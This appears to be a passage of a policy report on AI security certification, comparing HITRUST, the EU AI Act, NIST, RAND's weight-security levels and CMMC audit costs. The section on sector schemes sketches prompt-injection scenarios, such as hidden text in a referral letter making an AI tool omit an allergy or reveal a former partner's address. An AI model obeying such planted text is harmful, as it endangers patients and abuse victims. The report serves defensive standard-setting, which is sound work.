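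Commenters saw a problem even with the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply," which NIST had used wherever AI made no real difference. For example, a model's weights can be encrypted like any other stored data. The commenters pointed out that in regulated industries, standard practice may also include legal requirements for safety and quality. NIST now prefers to say that it identified no AI-specific considerations.

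NIST found it fairly easy to list outcomes that apply to everybody, but much harder to rank them. This matters for certification because a pass mark is a kind of ranking. HITRUST's average, for example, gives a zero for input filtering the same weight as a zero for keeping a threat register in every industry.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act sets the same security requirement for high-risk systems in all industries, a class that includes credit scoring and AI in medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also have measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

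The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the law on the points the standard covers unless shown otherwise. A provider can prove compliance in other ways, but it then has to show for itself how its system meets the law.

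The requirement has been delayed, and one stated reason is that the standards are late. Dhiman reports that most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to apply these duties from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Until the Commission lists a standard, certification against it cannot give a presumption of conformity. Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, as proof of compliance with the Act. The letter company's salespeople should probably understand this distinction before they visit a European bank.

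The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a system of European security certificates. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system with one of these certificates is presumed to meet the security requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers them. The first scheme, EUCC, evaluates hardware and software products such as smart cards. It wasn't designed around prompt injection or poisoned training data, so the presumption would depend heavily on what a given certificate covers. Private certificates such as HITRUST's or STAR for AI don't give this presumption.

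Following ETSI EN 304 223 does not by itself give a company this presumption. The standard is based on a voluntary code of practice on AI security that the UK government published in January 2025. The code has 13 principles, which cover a system from design to disposal and give separate duties to developers, operators and those who look after data. ETSI, a European standards body best known for telecoms, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and into a full European standard at the end of that year. The standard sets a baseline for all industries, but a European standard becomes a harmonised one only when the Commission lists it for a particular law. Without that listing, regulators don't have to presume that a company following EN 304 223 complies with the law, although the company may be more secure and can tell its customers so.

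The European design is therefore closer to a core of shared requirements with sector-specific procedures than to a single scheme. If the letter company built a tool that counted as a medical device, the tool would have to meet the general security requirement, but its assessment would follow the existing process for medical devices.

### What a crosswalk leaves out

Because so many of these lists are in use, companies want to know how much of one counts towards another. Bregkou reports how the AI Controls Matrix compares with five other frameworks. AIC4 is a German government catalogue for AI cloud services. The NIST row covers the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance, and a companion document on generative AI.

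| Framework | Matrix controls it covers fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI framework and generative AI companion | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The ISO figure looks high for a standard with 38 controls in its annex, perhaps because one general control can match several specific ones. Bregkou says that ISO/IEC 42001 sets high-level objectives, while the matrix explains how to put them into practice. A company could therefore meet the ISO requirement without implementing the matching control in the matrix.

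The AIUC-1 figure is probably too low. Bregkou explains that 97 of the 104 missing controls concern subjects such as physical security and staff, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. The other seven include a control against prompt injection. AIUC-1 has adversarial tests for prompt injection, but the crosswalk compares written controls, so a test doesn't necessarily count as a match. A bank may still learn more about prompt injection from those tests than from a written description of a defence.

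Logging is one control that illustrates these problems. The AI Controls Matrix, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act all require some logging of what an AI system does, so a crosswalk could reasonably put these requirements in one row.

| Framework | What it requires | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | The company logs and monitors all inputs, both content and metadata | Logs from every route into the application, with the user, time, source and feature used; a sample of requests and responses |
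| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation decides when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | The decision, and evidence that logging is on |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | The system can automatically record events that help to trace risks and monitor its operation | Technical documentation for that system, and logs that the provider keeps for at least six months |

Suppose the letter company records the time, the doctor's account, the model version and whether the tool produced a draft. It leaves out the text of the request because it contains the patient's record. An ISO auditor could accept this log. If the tool were high-risk under the AI Act, the log's compliance would depend on whether somebody could trace a dangerous letter back to its cause without the text. The log fails the matrix's control as written, because that control covers content.

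The company could start storing the full text, but the matrix's audit guidelines for application providers also require the auditor to check that logs leave out sensitive personal data, unless the AI feature needs it and the company protects it properly. That rule might affect one message in a hundred in a shop's chatbot and nearly every message in the letter tool. Each auditor has to decide whether to accept full-text logs unless a hospital overlay settles the matter, for instance by allowing full text in an encrypted store for 30 days.

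The evidence also changes with the company's role. Under the Alliance's guidelines on log records, auditors of application providers should sample complete cycles of requests and responses. For model providers, the guidelines call for inputs and summaries of outputs "where feasible". The letter company and its supplier could both pass the same control with quite different logs.

Dhiman's August 2026 comparison of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI framework and the AI Act found the same pattern on a larger scale. All three treat governance as continuous, organise it around risk, and call for documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. But ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, NIST's framework to the work of managing risk, and the AI Act to particular systems and the companies responsible for them. A single control in one may correspond to several in another.

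The three can also lead to different conclusions about the same system. In one of Dhiman's examples, software decides which scans a radiologist should read first. The hospital's measurements might show that little risk remains, but the software is still high-risk in law. Dhiman recommends recording each conclusion separately, because averaging them would hide the legal conclusion.

Dhiman still thinks that a company can run one set of controls and keep one store of evidence for all three. In the radiology example, the results of clinical validation, robustness tests and security work go into one file, which the company can use for Article 15, NIST's framework and ISO's annex. This seems right. Crosswalks are most useful for helping a company find evidence it already has, though they can't establish that the evidence will be enough. Dhiman has not yet tried the method on real systems to measure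 how much duplicated work it saves.

Dhiman's own table shows the limits. It puts the AI Act's articles on documentation and logging in the same row as ISO/IEC 42001's documented information and Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls an organisation has chosen and why. But an organisation can have an excellent statement without keeping any logs.

Some crosswalks avoid part of the problem by starting from attacks. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. The letter company can look up prompt injection and see which controls deal with it, but it still has to check what proof each framework requires.

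### Accepting another scheme's certificate

Mutual recognition goes further than a crosswalk because the accepting scheme gives up the right to check again. If the bank's scheme accepts the hospital scheme's result on access control, the bank relies on an assessor it didn't choose and a test it didn't write.

STAR for AI offers one-way recognition of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) describes how a company with a certificate can add a software-scored questionnaire and receive provisional recognition at STAR's second level. The Alliance accepts the certificate as proof of the management system but relies on the company's own answers for the specific AI controls, so a bank that wants those controls tested still needs a full assessment.

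Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept each other's security certificates for IT products, but in most cases only up to a fairly low level of scrutiny. For more demanding evaluations, countries generally want their own people to do the work. AI schemes will probably develop in a similar way, with a bank accepting a hospital's certificate for passwords and backups but not for defences against attacks on the model.

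Recognition also lets suppliers shop around. If three schemes accept each other's certificates in full, the letter company will choose the cheapest and easiest, and the other two will lose customers unless they become easier too. Limiting recognition to requirements with the same tests and sample sizes prevents most of this, but also rules out many of the matches in a typical crosswalk.

Whoever recognises a framework can also withdraw that recognition. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI law let companies base a legal defence on either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

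### The case for sector schemes

Attackers want different things from different industries. An attacker might hide text in a referral letter to make an AI tool leave out an allergy, in a complaint to a bank to make it promise compensation, or in a letter to a benefits department to make it reveal the current address of a former partner who moved away to escape violence. All three are prompt injection, and the same filter might stop them all, but a tester who has worked only with banks may not think to test whether the tool reveals addresses.

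The harm that the defence itself can cause also differs. Suppose the filter blocks one genuine letter in fifty. The bank can ask the customer to write again, but a blocked referral at the hospital could delay treatment. A filter that the bank's assessor would praise for its caution might therefore be unacceptable at the hospital.

Many industries also have regulators that already inspect companies. A bank supervisor or medical device authority hears about incidents and can demand records and order changes, whereas a private scheme owner has no such powers over a company that hasn't signed up. A scheme tied to such a regulator can draw on incidents that companies would not publish. Large buyers can act similarly. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the 2026 US defence authorisation act directs the Pentagon to develop its own security framework for the AI it buys.

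The main weakness of this argument is that an industry is a crude guide to how an AI system can fail. A hospital's payroll chatbot has more in common with a bank's payroll chatbot than with the hospital's software for reading scans. Separate schemes for each industry would send the two chatbots to different assessors with different lists of controls, and could put the hospital's chatbot and scan reader under the same list. NIST avoids this by writing overlays for particular uses of AI.

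Most of the differences above concern how to test a control and how much error to accept, and very few concern whether the control should exist. This favours a common core of controls with the same wording and basic evidence across sectors. Sector bodies would write the attack scenarios and set the acceptable error rates and log retention periods. Separate schemes make more sense where a regulator already has the inspectors and legal powers, as with medical devices, or where the buyer can't share its threat information, as in defence.

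Even separate schemes can use the same names for attacks. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI that concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST wants it to give other standards a common language. If the hospital's assessor and the bank's assessor both use it, the letter company can at least tell when both have found the same problem.

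Overlays also need limits. If a sector body can delete core controls without telling anyone, certificates with the same name will soon mean different things in different industries. The scheme owner could let overlays add or tighten controls freely, but require the certificate to list any they remove. The owner also has to specify which overlay takes precedence when two conflict, as they might over storing patients' records in logs. Otherwise the letter company will get different answers about the same log from the hospital's assessor and the government department's.

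## How should requirements rise with risk?

A scheme with a common core and overlays still needs a rule for how much to demand of each organisation. A hospital's payroll chatbot, a calculator that works out drug doses and the files of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) need different amounts of protection. A scheme owner can grade requirements by the technology a system uses, the harm a failure would do, or the attacker the system has to resist. HITRUST mostly grades them by technology and the EU's AI Act by harm, while the American research organisation RAND (2024) grades them by attacker. These methods can lead to very different requirements for the same system.

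### Grading by technology

HITRUST selects its AI requirements by asking a company what kind of model it uses. A rule-based system, which applies if-then rules that people wrote, gets 27 requirements. A predictive model, which has learned from past data to classify or forecast, gets the same 27 plus nine more. A generative model gets all 36 plus another five, for a total of 41.

HITRUST then asks whether the company used confidential or regulated data to train or tune the model, or in retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the user's request. It also asks whether the model's design and parameters are confidential to the company. Each yes can add requirements, for instance on encryption and using less data.

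| Type of model | Neither applies | Sensitive data only | Confidential model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Predictive | 36 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Generative | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 |

The generative row stops at 44, apparently because the two requirements for a confidential model are among the three for sensitive data. HITRUST says that sensitive data adds three requirements, but the predictive row of its table adds only two. If a product contains several models, the company selects every type that applies and answers the other questions for the most sensitive case.

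The letter company's tool starts at 41 AI requirements because its model is generative, and gets three more because it adds patients' records to the prompts. The last question adds none, because the model's parameters may well be secret, but they are the provider's secret and not the company's. With the base assessment, the 44 AI requirements bring the total to 88 for an e1, 226 for an i1, and more for an r2.

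This way of grading is sound because the technology largely determines which attacks are possible. For example, an attacker cannot poison the training data of a system that never learned from data. The answers are also easy to check, because an assessor can see from the code whether a product calls a generative model, whereas two honest people may disagree about how serious a mistake would be.

The question about data is a little easier to avoid, since it covers only training, tuning and retrieval. If doctors had to paste the patient's record into the letter tool themselves, the company could arguably answer no and drop to 41 requirements, even though the model would still receive the same diagnoses.

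A bigger problem is that none of these questions covers what happens when the system goes wrong. HITRUST gives prescription dosing calculators as an example of rule-based AI. Such a calculator gets 27 requirements whether it works out antacid doses for adults or chemotherapy doses for children. The payroll chatbot gets 44 if it looks up payslips to answer questions.

HITRUST could reply that the calculator has fewer weaknesses. It has no prompt to inject and no training data to poison, so it doesn't need requirements on those subjects, and its list can be shorter. But an attacker who changes one number in the calculator's dosing table could overdose every patient on that drug, so the controls on who may change the table, and who checks the change, have to work almost every time.

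HITRUST's tailoring can't require that extra certainty. Suppose the owner changed the dosing calculator's rules 40 times in a year and one change was unauthorised. HITRUST's minimum sample for that many changes is three, which gives the assessor a 7.5% chance of picking the unauthorised one. The minimum would be the same for 40 changes to the payroll chatbot, where three is probably enough. The assessor should check all 40 changes to the calculator, which might take an extra day or two.

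HITRUST does consider harm in its requirement on threat modelling (working out how someone could attack the system and what would stop them). The company must consider whether it needs further countermeasures, given its own tolerance for risk and the system's risk category. A conscientious owner of a dosing calculator would add several, but a careless one could decide that the existing controls are enough.

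The choice of base assessment makes up for some of this. Moving from an e1 to an i1 adds 138 requirements, far more than the 17 that separate the shortest AI list from the longest. An r2, whose requirements depend on the organisation's risks, adds more still. Much of what protects a dosing calculator is ordinary security, such as access rights and control over software changes, so a calculator with an r2 and 27 AI requirements could be well protected.

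However, the company chooses the base assessment unless a customer insists on a particular one. It can also take the AI certification alone. If a hospital asks only for "HITRUST AI certification", the software that sets its chemotherapy doses might therefore be assessed against 27 requirements.

HITRUST does apply one harm-based rule directly. It refuses to certify AI that the law bans in the assessed organisation's jurisdiction. In the EU, this excludes AI in the AI Act's top class, "unacceptable risk".

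### Grading by harm

Dhiman describes the Act's four risk classes. The Act prohibits practices that pose an unacceptable risk. Since 2 December 2026, these have included tools for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but carry most of the duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight and security. Limited-risk systems must disclose what they are, so a chatbot must tell people that they are talking to AI. The Act leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated.

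A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Under Annex I, it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Under Annex III, its provider intends it for a listed use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing, or deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

The Act's high-risk category has already changed, although the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 took most AI in machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules and left it to machinery law. They also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so an AI function that only assists users or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk automatically, as long as its failure wouldn't endanger health or safety.

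A tool's class depends heavily on its intended purpose, which the law defines by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the letter company advertises that its tool "drafts letters for a doctor to check", the tool is probably in one of the two lower classes. It is probably a medical device, and quite possibly high-risk, if the company advertises that it "spots drug interactions your doctors missed". The code could be identical in both cases. The company therefore has a reason not to advertise the second use, even if it knows that doctors have started to rely on the tool to catch drug interactions they missed.

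The law firm Gowling WLG points out that a provider that classifies its system too high pays for unnecessary work and may miss its market, while one that classifies it too low risks fines and losing access to the market. The cost of classifying too high is certain, but the penalties for classifying too low depend on somebody noticing. If compliance costs €200,000 and the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of a €1 million penalty, the expected penalty is only €100,000, so the lower classification is cheaper.

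An exception also covers systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Suppose the benefits department uses a version of the letter tool that reads each claim and highlights missing documents. The letter company could reasonably call that a narrow procedural task. But an official with two hundred claims to get through may start refusing the highlighted ones, and the tool would then influence who receives benefits even though nobody had changed its description.

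The European Commission proposed that providers who rely on this exception should no longer have to register their systems in the EU database. Cooley reports that the Parliament and the member states rejected this and kept registration, with a simpler procedure. This gives the authorities a list of companies that have exempted themselves, but it doesn't include companies that describe their products as falling outside Annex III altogether.

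Examples may help classify the hardest cases. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, include examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. A company can still argue about a definition, but it will find it harder to argue that its product differs from a closely matching example.

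Dhiman reports a more basic criticism from scholars, that the Act doesn't really measure harm. A system's class depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list that lawmakers drew up in advance, and much less on how likely and severe the damage would be in a particular setting. The list has the advantage that anyone can read it, whereas providers measuring their own risk would also choose how to measure it.

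The Act handles the dosing calculator no better than HITRUST does. Under the Act's recitals, the definition of AI should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. A simple calculator would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although medical device law would still apply. So even the best-known law that grades AI by harm applies only to systems that meet a technical definition.

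### Grading by attacker

RAND's levels concern the theft of model weights. Its researchers listed 38 ways to steal them, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They used interviews with 32 experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. They placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight attacks were probably feasible only for states and similar organisations, so defences against them begin at Security Level 4 (SL4).

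*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RAND's definitions of the attackers. The people, time and money in the table below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers to withstand | Size of the operation | One of the defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Logins that need more than a password |
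| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
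| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also implemented everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND describes systems at the first four levels as likely to stop the attackers each level targets. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attackers SL5 targets, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

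An advantage of this method is that every control has a reason. It also shows why extra effort in one area can't make up for neglect in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen if it leaves a spare copy unguarded. In HITRUST's averaged score, however, the strong software security would partly offset the unguarded copy.

A company can also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In one example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. At the first two levels, the measures for insights resemble ordinary good practice. At the top two, they include shielded buildings,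 government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which would change how the whole company works.

RAND's lists of defences don't fit the letter tool, because the company has no weights to protect and the lists leave out data poisoning and most prompt injection, which are rarely steps in stealing a model. RAND's method of setting levels by type of attacker could still fit. A criminal group that scans the internet for badly protected patient records is an SL2 attacker, but becomes an SL3 attacker if it picks out this company and spends months on it. A scheme could require a small supplier to withstand the scan, and tell the hospital plainly that nobody has tested the supplier against the months-long attack.

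One weakness is that a budget of $10,000 won't always buy the same attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models themselves to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. A company could therefore keep every control that SL2 lists but gradually stop being safe from SL2 attackers.

### Specifying the top level

RAND said that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level, SL5, into a standard. The preliminary draft from March is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant to help AI developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need it.

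In the draft, all work on protected models happens on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in enclaves within that network, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works even if every other defence fails. If a model's files total one terabyte and the link out of the enclave carries one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months of uninterrupted copying. The limit also obstructs the company's own researchers, who may be unable to train one model across several sites.

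Thiergart and colleagues say they aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or that encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by the most capable states. They also say they have no reliable way to detect malicious content in the outside data that developers need for training.

The draft takes its building rules from the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but it has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the building. This makes physical security a matter of self-assessment at the level where a mistake would matter most.

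### Why the levels are hard to verify

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, based on work that more than 20 experts helped to rank. Ways to assess and audit AI companies came seventh for importance. According to the agenda, organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance with existing frameworks, including RAND's levels. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both the agenda and the RAND report, so this criticism comes partly from people who designed the levels.

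The levels are hard to assess partly because they describe a result, that a certain kind of attacker fails, while assessors normally check measures. Two companies can both have "an insider threat programme", which RAND lists at SL3, but one programme may be only a yearly slide presentation. Gekker and colleagues want standards that say concretely what each level requires, when it applies and how to verify it. They also report that the field doesn't agree on what to test, and that reliable tools don't yet exist for many attacks specific to AI. They warn that compliance could become "a box-checking exercise" without tests of real security.

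A scheme could instead test a company's security by attacking it, but a realistic test costs about as much as the attack. To fully imitate an SL3 attacker, the scheme would have to employ ten professionals for several months, at a cost of up to $1 million. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving testers some of what a strong attacker would obtain, such as an insider's login or knowledge of the system's design. This saves the months an attacker would spend getting in, but the scheme then has to assume that the attacker would have succeeded. According to their agenda, commercial testers can generally imitate SL3 attackers and some SL4 attackers, but no commercial service can fully imitate SL5 attackers.

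Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. That is a reason for caution about the proposed remedies. The diagnosis is easier to accept, since RAND had already said that judging which real systems meet RAND's requirements is difficult and even controversial. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker.

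A scheme that certified SL1 and SL2 would have a fairly solid basis. At SL4 or SL5, a certifier could honestly certify that the company has the listed measures and that a named team failed to get past them under stated conditions, but not yet that a state attacker would fail.

### Four systems, graded three ways

The table below applies the three methods to systems from different industries. The attackers in the last column are plausible guesses.

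| System | HITRUST's AI requirements | Likely position under the AI Act | A determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll chatbot that looks up payslips | 44 | Limited risk | Criminals who want bank details |
| Letter tool that only drafts | 44 | Limited or minimal risk | Criminals who want patient records |
| Rule-based calculator for chemotherapy doses | 27 | Probably outside the Act, but covered by medical device law | An insider, or criminals holding the hospital to ransom |
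| A frontier developer's own model | 43 or 44 | Separate rules for general-purpose models | A foreign intelligence service |

HITRUST's AI list is about the same length for the payroll chatbot and the frontier model, and shortest for the system most likely to cause an accidental death. The AI Act treats the chatbot and the letter tool similarly, although a leaked diagnosis can do more lasting damage than a leaked payslip. Grading by attacker clearly separates the frontier model from the rest but gives little guidance on the calculator, where an honest employee's small error could do as much harm as an attack.

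### The case for one list

Because the three methods disagree, a scheme could drop grading and make every organisation meet the same requirements, which is a better idea than it first appears.

A uniform certificate is easy to read because a buyer only needs to know whether the supplier passed. HITRUST's tailoring questions can produce seven different numbers of AI requirements, which makes 21 combinations with the three base assessments, not counting the stand-alone option. The hospital's security officer, who has sixty suppliers, would need to know which combination each supplier has and whether it suits the product.

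One list is also hard to game. Grades give companies a reason to seek the cheaper classification, and the money they spend on lawyers, careful product descriptions and lobbying to get it makes nobody safer. With one list, there is no classification for assessors to check or companies to dispute.

A uniform scheme would also make results comparable. An insurer that wants to know whether certified companies make fewer claims needs large groups that met the same requirements. Under a uniform scheme, it could study 1,000 certified companies together. If they were split across 21 combinations, each would have fewer than 50 companies on average, and serious breaches are rare enough that a group of 50 might not have any.

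The strongest argument for uniform requirements may be how attackers choose targets. A grade reflects someone's forecast of how much a system matters, and attackers may judge that differently. If a payroll chatbot has a low grade but shares a server with patient records, a sensible attacker would start with the chatbot. A public registry of grades would even show attackers which systems face weaker requirements. Under a uniform scheme, no group of systems is held to a lower standard.

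RAND's comparison of security frameworks provides some support for this. Flexible frameworks let each organisation adapt security to its needs, but organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of how much security is enough. RAND finds this acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when the wider public bears the consequences. A hospital's patients would bear most of the consequences of the letter company's decisions.

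### Where one list fails

The scheme owner has to decide how strict to make the single list. If it requires an isolated network for the sake of frontier developers, the letter company can't pass, since its tool only works online. If it leaves out everything that fifteen people can't manage, a frontier developer can pass without defences against the attackers most interested in it. Companies shut out of the scheme would also form a weak tier of their own, with no certificate and no checks.

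Even a uniform list needs tailoring. If the dosing calculator had to meet all 44 AI requirements, its owner would mark the ones about generative models as not applicable, and the assessor would have to accept or reject each one. Every assessor would make these decisions separately, so the results would be less consistent than if they all used three published questions.

The points about gaming and weak tiers are harder to dismiss, and they are a reason to set a common minimum for every organisation and have higher grades only add to it. HITRUST already works roughly like this. It rejects "one size fits all" but sets a minimum of 27 AI requirements for everybody.

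The minimum should cover attacks that anyone can carry out. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several as feasible even for amateurs, including those using exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A small company has no good excuse for failing to defend against these. A low-grade system that can reach a high-grade one should take the higher grade, just as HITRUST makes a company with several models answer for the most sensitive one. The payroll chatbot would then have to either move to its own server or meet the requirements for patient records.

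Above the minimum, technology, harm and attacker can each serve a different purpose. Technology would determine which extra controls apply, so the calculator would still not need input filtering. Harm would determine how thoroughly the assessor tests, so the calculator's owner would have to show the assessor all 40 changes to its dosing rules instead of three. Grades based on attackers would matter mainly for the few organisations that hold something a state would want to steal. Two or three grades of harm are probably enough, because each additional grade creates another boundary to argue about and divides the insurer's data into smaller groups.

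The supplier is a poor choice to assign the grade of harm because it pays for the extra testing and could lower the grade by rewriting its website. The hospital knows better how its doctors use the letter tool, but if a higher grade costs it nothing, it may demand the top grade from all sixty suppliers, including the one that runs the canteen menu. The scheme owner could require a customer that asks for the top grade to name the harm it is worried about, so that the assessor knows what to test for.

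## How can small organisations be certified without being priced out?

A minimum that applies to every organisation only works if the smallest ones can afford to show that they meet it. Much of that cost doesn't depend on an organisation's size. The letter company needs one register of AI threats, one incident plan and one round of attack tests for its tool. A competitor with 1,500 staff and a similar tool needs much the same, but can spread the cost over a hundred times as many people.

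In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended compulsory outside audits under CMMC, its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, four months before they were due to start. It did so largely because of what the audits would cost small firms. CMMC doesn't test AI, but Congress has told the Pentagon to build AI security requirements on frameworks that include CMMC.

### What a small firm pays

Most of the dispute concerns Level 2 of CMMC, which covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at this level would cost a small firm $104,670 over three years and a larger firm $117,768. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon's estimates for all types of assessment range from $4,042, for a larger firm that assesses itself at Level 1, up to that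 $117,768.

| Pentagon estimate | Firm of 15: total | Per employee | Firm of 1,000: total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, one year | $5,977 | $398 | $4,042 | $4 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, three years | $104,670 | $6,978 | $117,768 | $118 |

The larger firm pays only about 13% more than the small firm for a Level 2 assessment, so the small firm pays 59 times as much per employee. At Level 1 the small firm pays more even in total, presumably because the Pentagon expects it to hire an outside company to run its computers.

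These estimates leave out most of the security work. The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) puts a small firm's total compliance costs at up to about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. For a firm of fifteen people, the first figure is nearly $40,000 per person. SBA was arguing for the suspension, and these look like high-end estimates. But on its figures, a small firm that self-assesses still faces about two-thirds of the cost.

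Market prices suggest the audit's share is even smaller. A consultant told ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, that many small businesses pay $50,000 to $100,000 for the assessment and the same amount again for help preparing for it. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, estimates that the assessment costs $30,000 to $50,000.

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements itself and has described what it spent money on. It has few IT staff, so it hired an outside provider. It also bought a government version of Microsoft's cloud, paid for a practice assessment, and wrote many documents, because the 110 requirements cover 320 points that an assessor checks. It found that the documents improved its security least for the effort, and that requiring more than a password to log in improved it most.

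A scheme could save small firms a lot of work by not requiring documents for controls that an assessor can check directly. For example, an assessor who watches an employee log in with a second factor doesn't also need a written policy requiring it. HITRUST, by contrast, marks organisations down for unwritten policies in its fuller assessments.

The Washington Technology opinion article *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) argues that much of this cost is for overdue work, because the Pentagon has required these controls of contractors for years and CMMC only checks them. That is a fair point about firms that never did the work, but a firm that did it all and can't afford to prove it would also lose its contracts.

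### Three levels and a deadline

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | An authorised outside assessor if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor; every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

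Before CMMC, contractors promised to meet the Pentagon's security requirements, but nobody routinely checked. In 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that contractors weren't consistently meeting them. The Pentagon couldn't inspect some 220,000 contractors itself, so the scheme's final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), relies on private assessors whom the contractors hire and pay. Contractors must also require any subcontractor that handles the protected information, however small, to meet the appropriate CMMC level.

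Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and lets the Pentagon ask for self-assessments in new contracts. Phase II, due exactly a year later, would have brought in the outside audits for Level 2. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II. Its announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under its new name.)

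The second reason was a shortage of assessors. More than 100,000 companies needed an audit, and roughly 100 assessors could carry one out, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, acknowledged the mismatch to reporters.

Contractors' security duties didn't change. The Phase I self-assessments continue, and so does the contract clause that requires the 110 controls. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* adds that the rule establishing the programme remains in place. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and sends its own assessors to selected firms. An honest small contractor therefore saves the price of the audit but still has to pay for the controls and the self-assessment.

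### Were there too few assessors?

The hundred assessors in the Pentagon's comparison are firms, and one firm can run several audits at once. The Cyber AB counted over 110 firms in August 2026, with more than 1,100 certified assessors between them. Summit 7's *Are There Really Too Few CMMC Assessors* (2026), a podcast by a company that sells compliance services, assumes that a team completes two audits a month. It calculates that the assessors could form at most 433 teams and that about half are available. That is roughly nine audits a year for each available assessor, or between four and five for each certified assessor.

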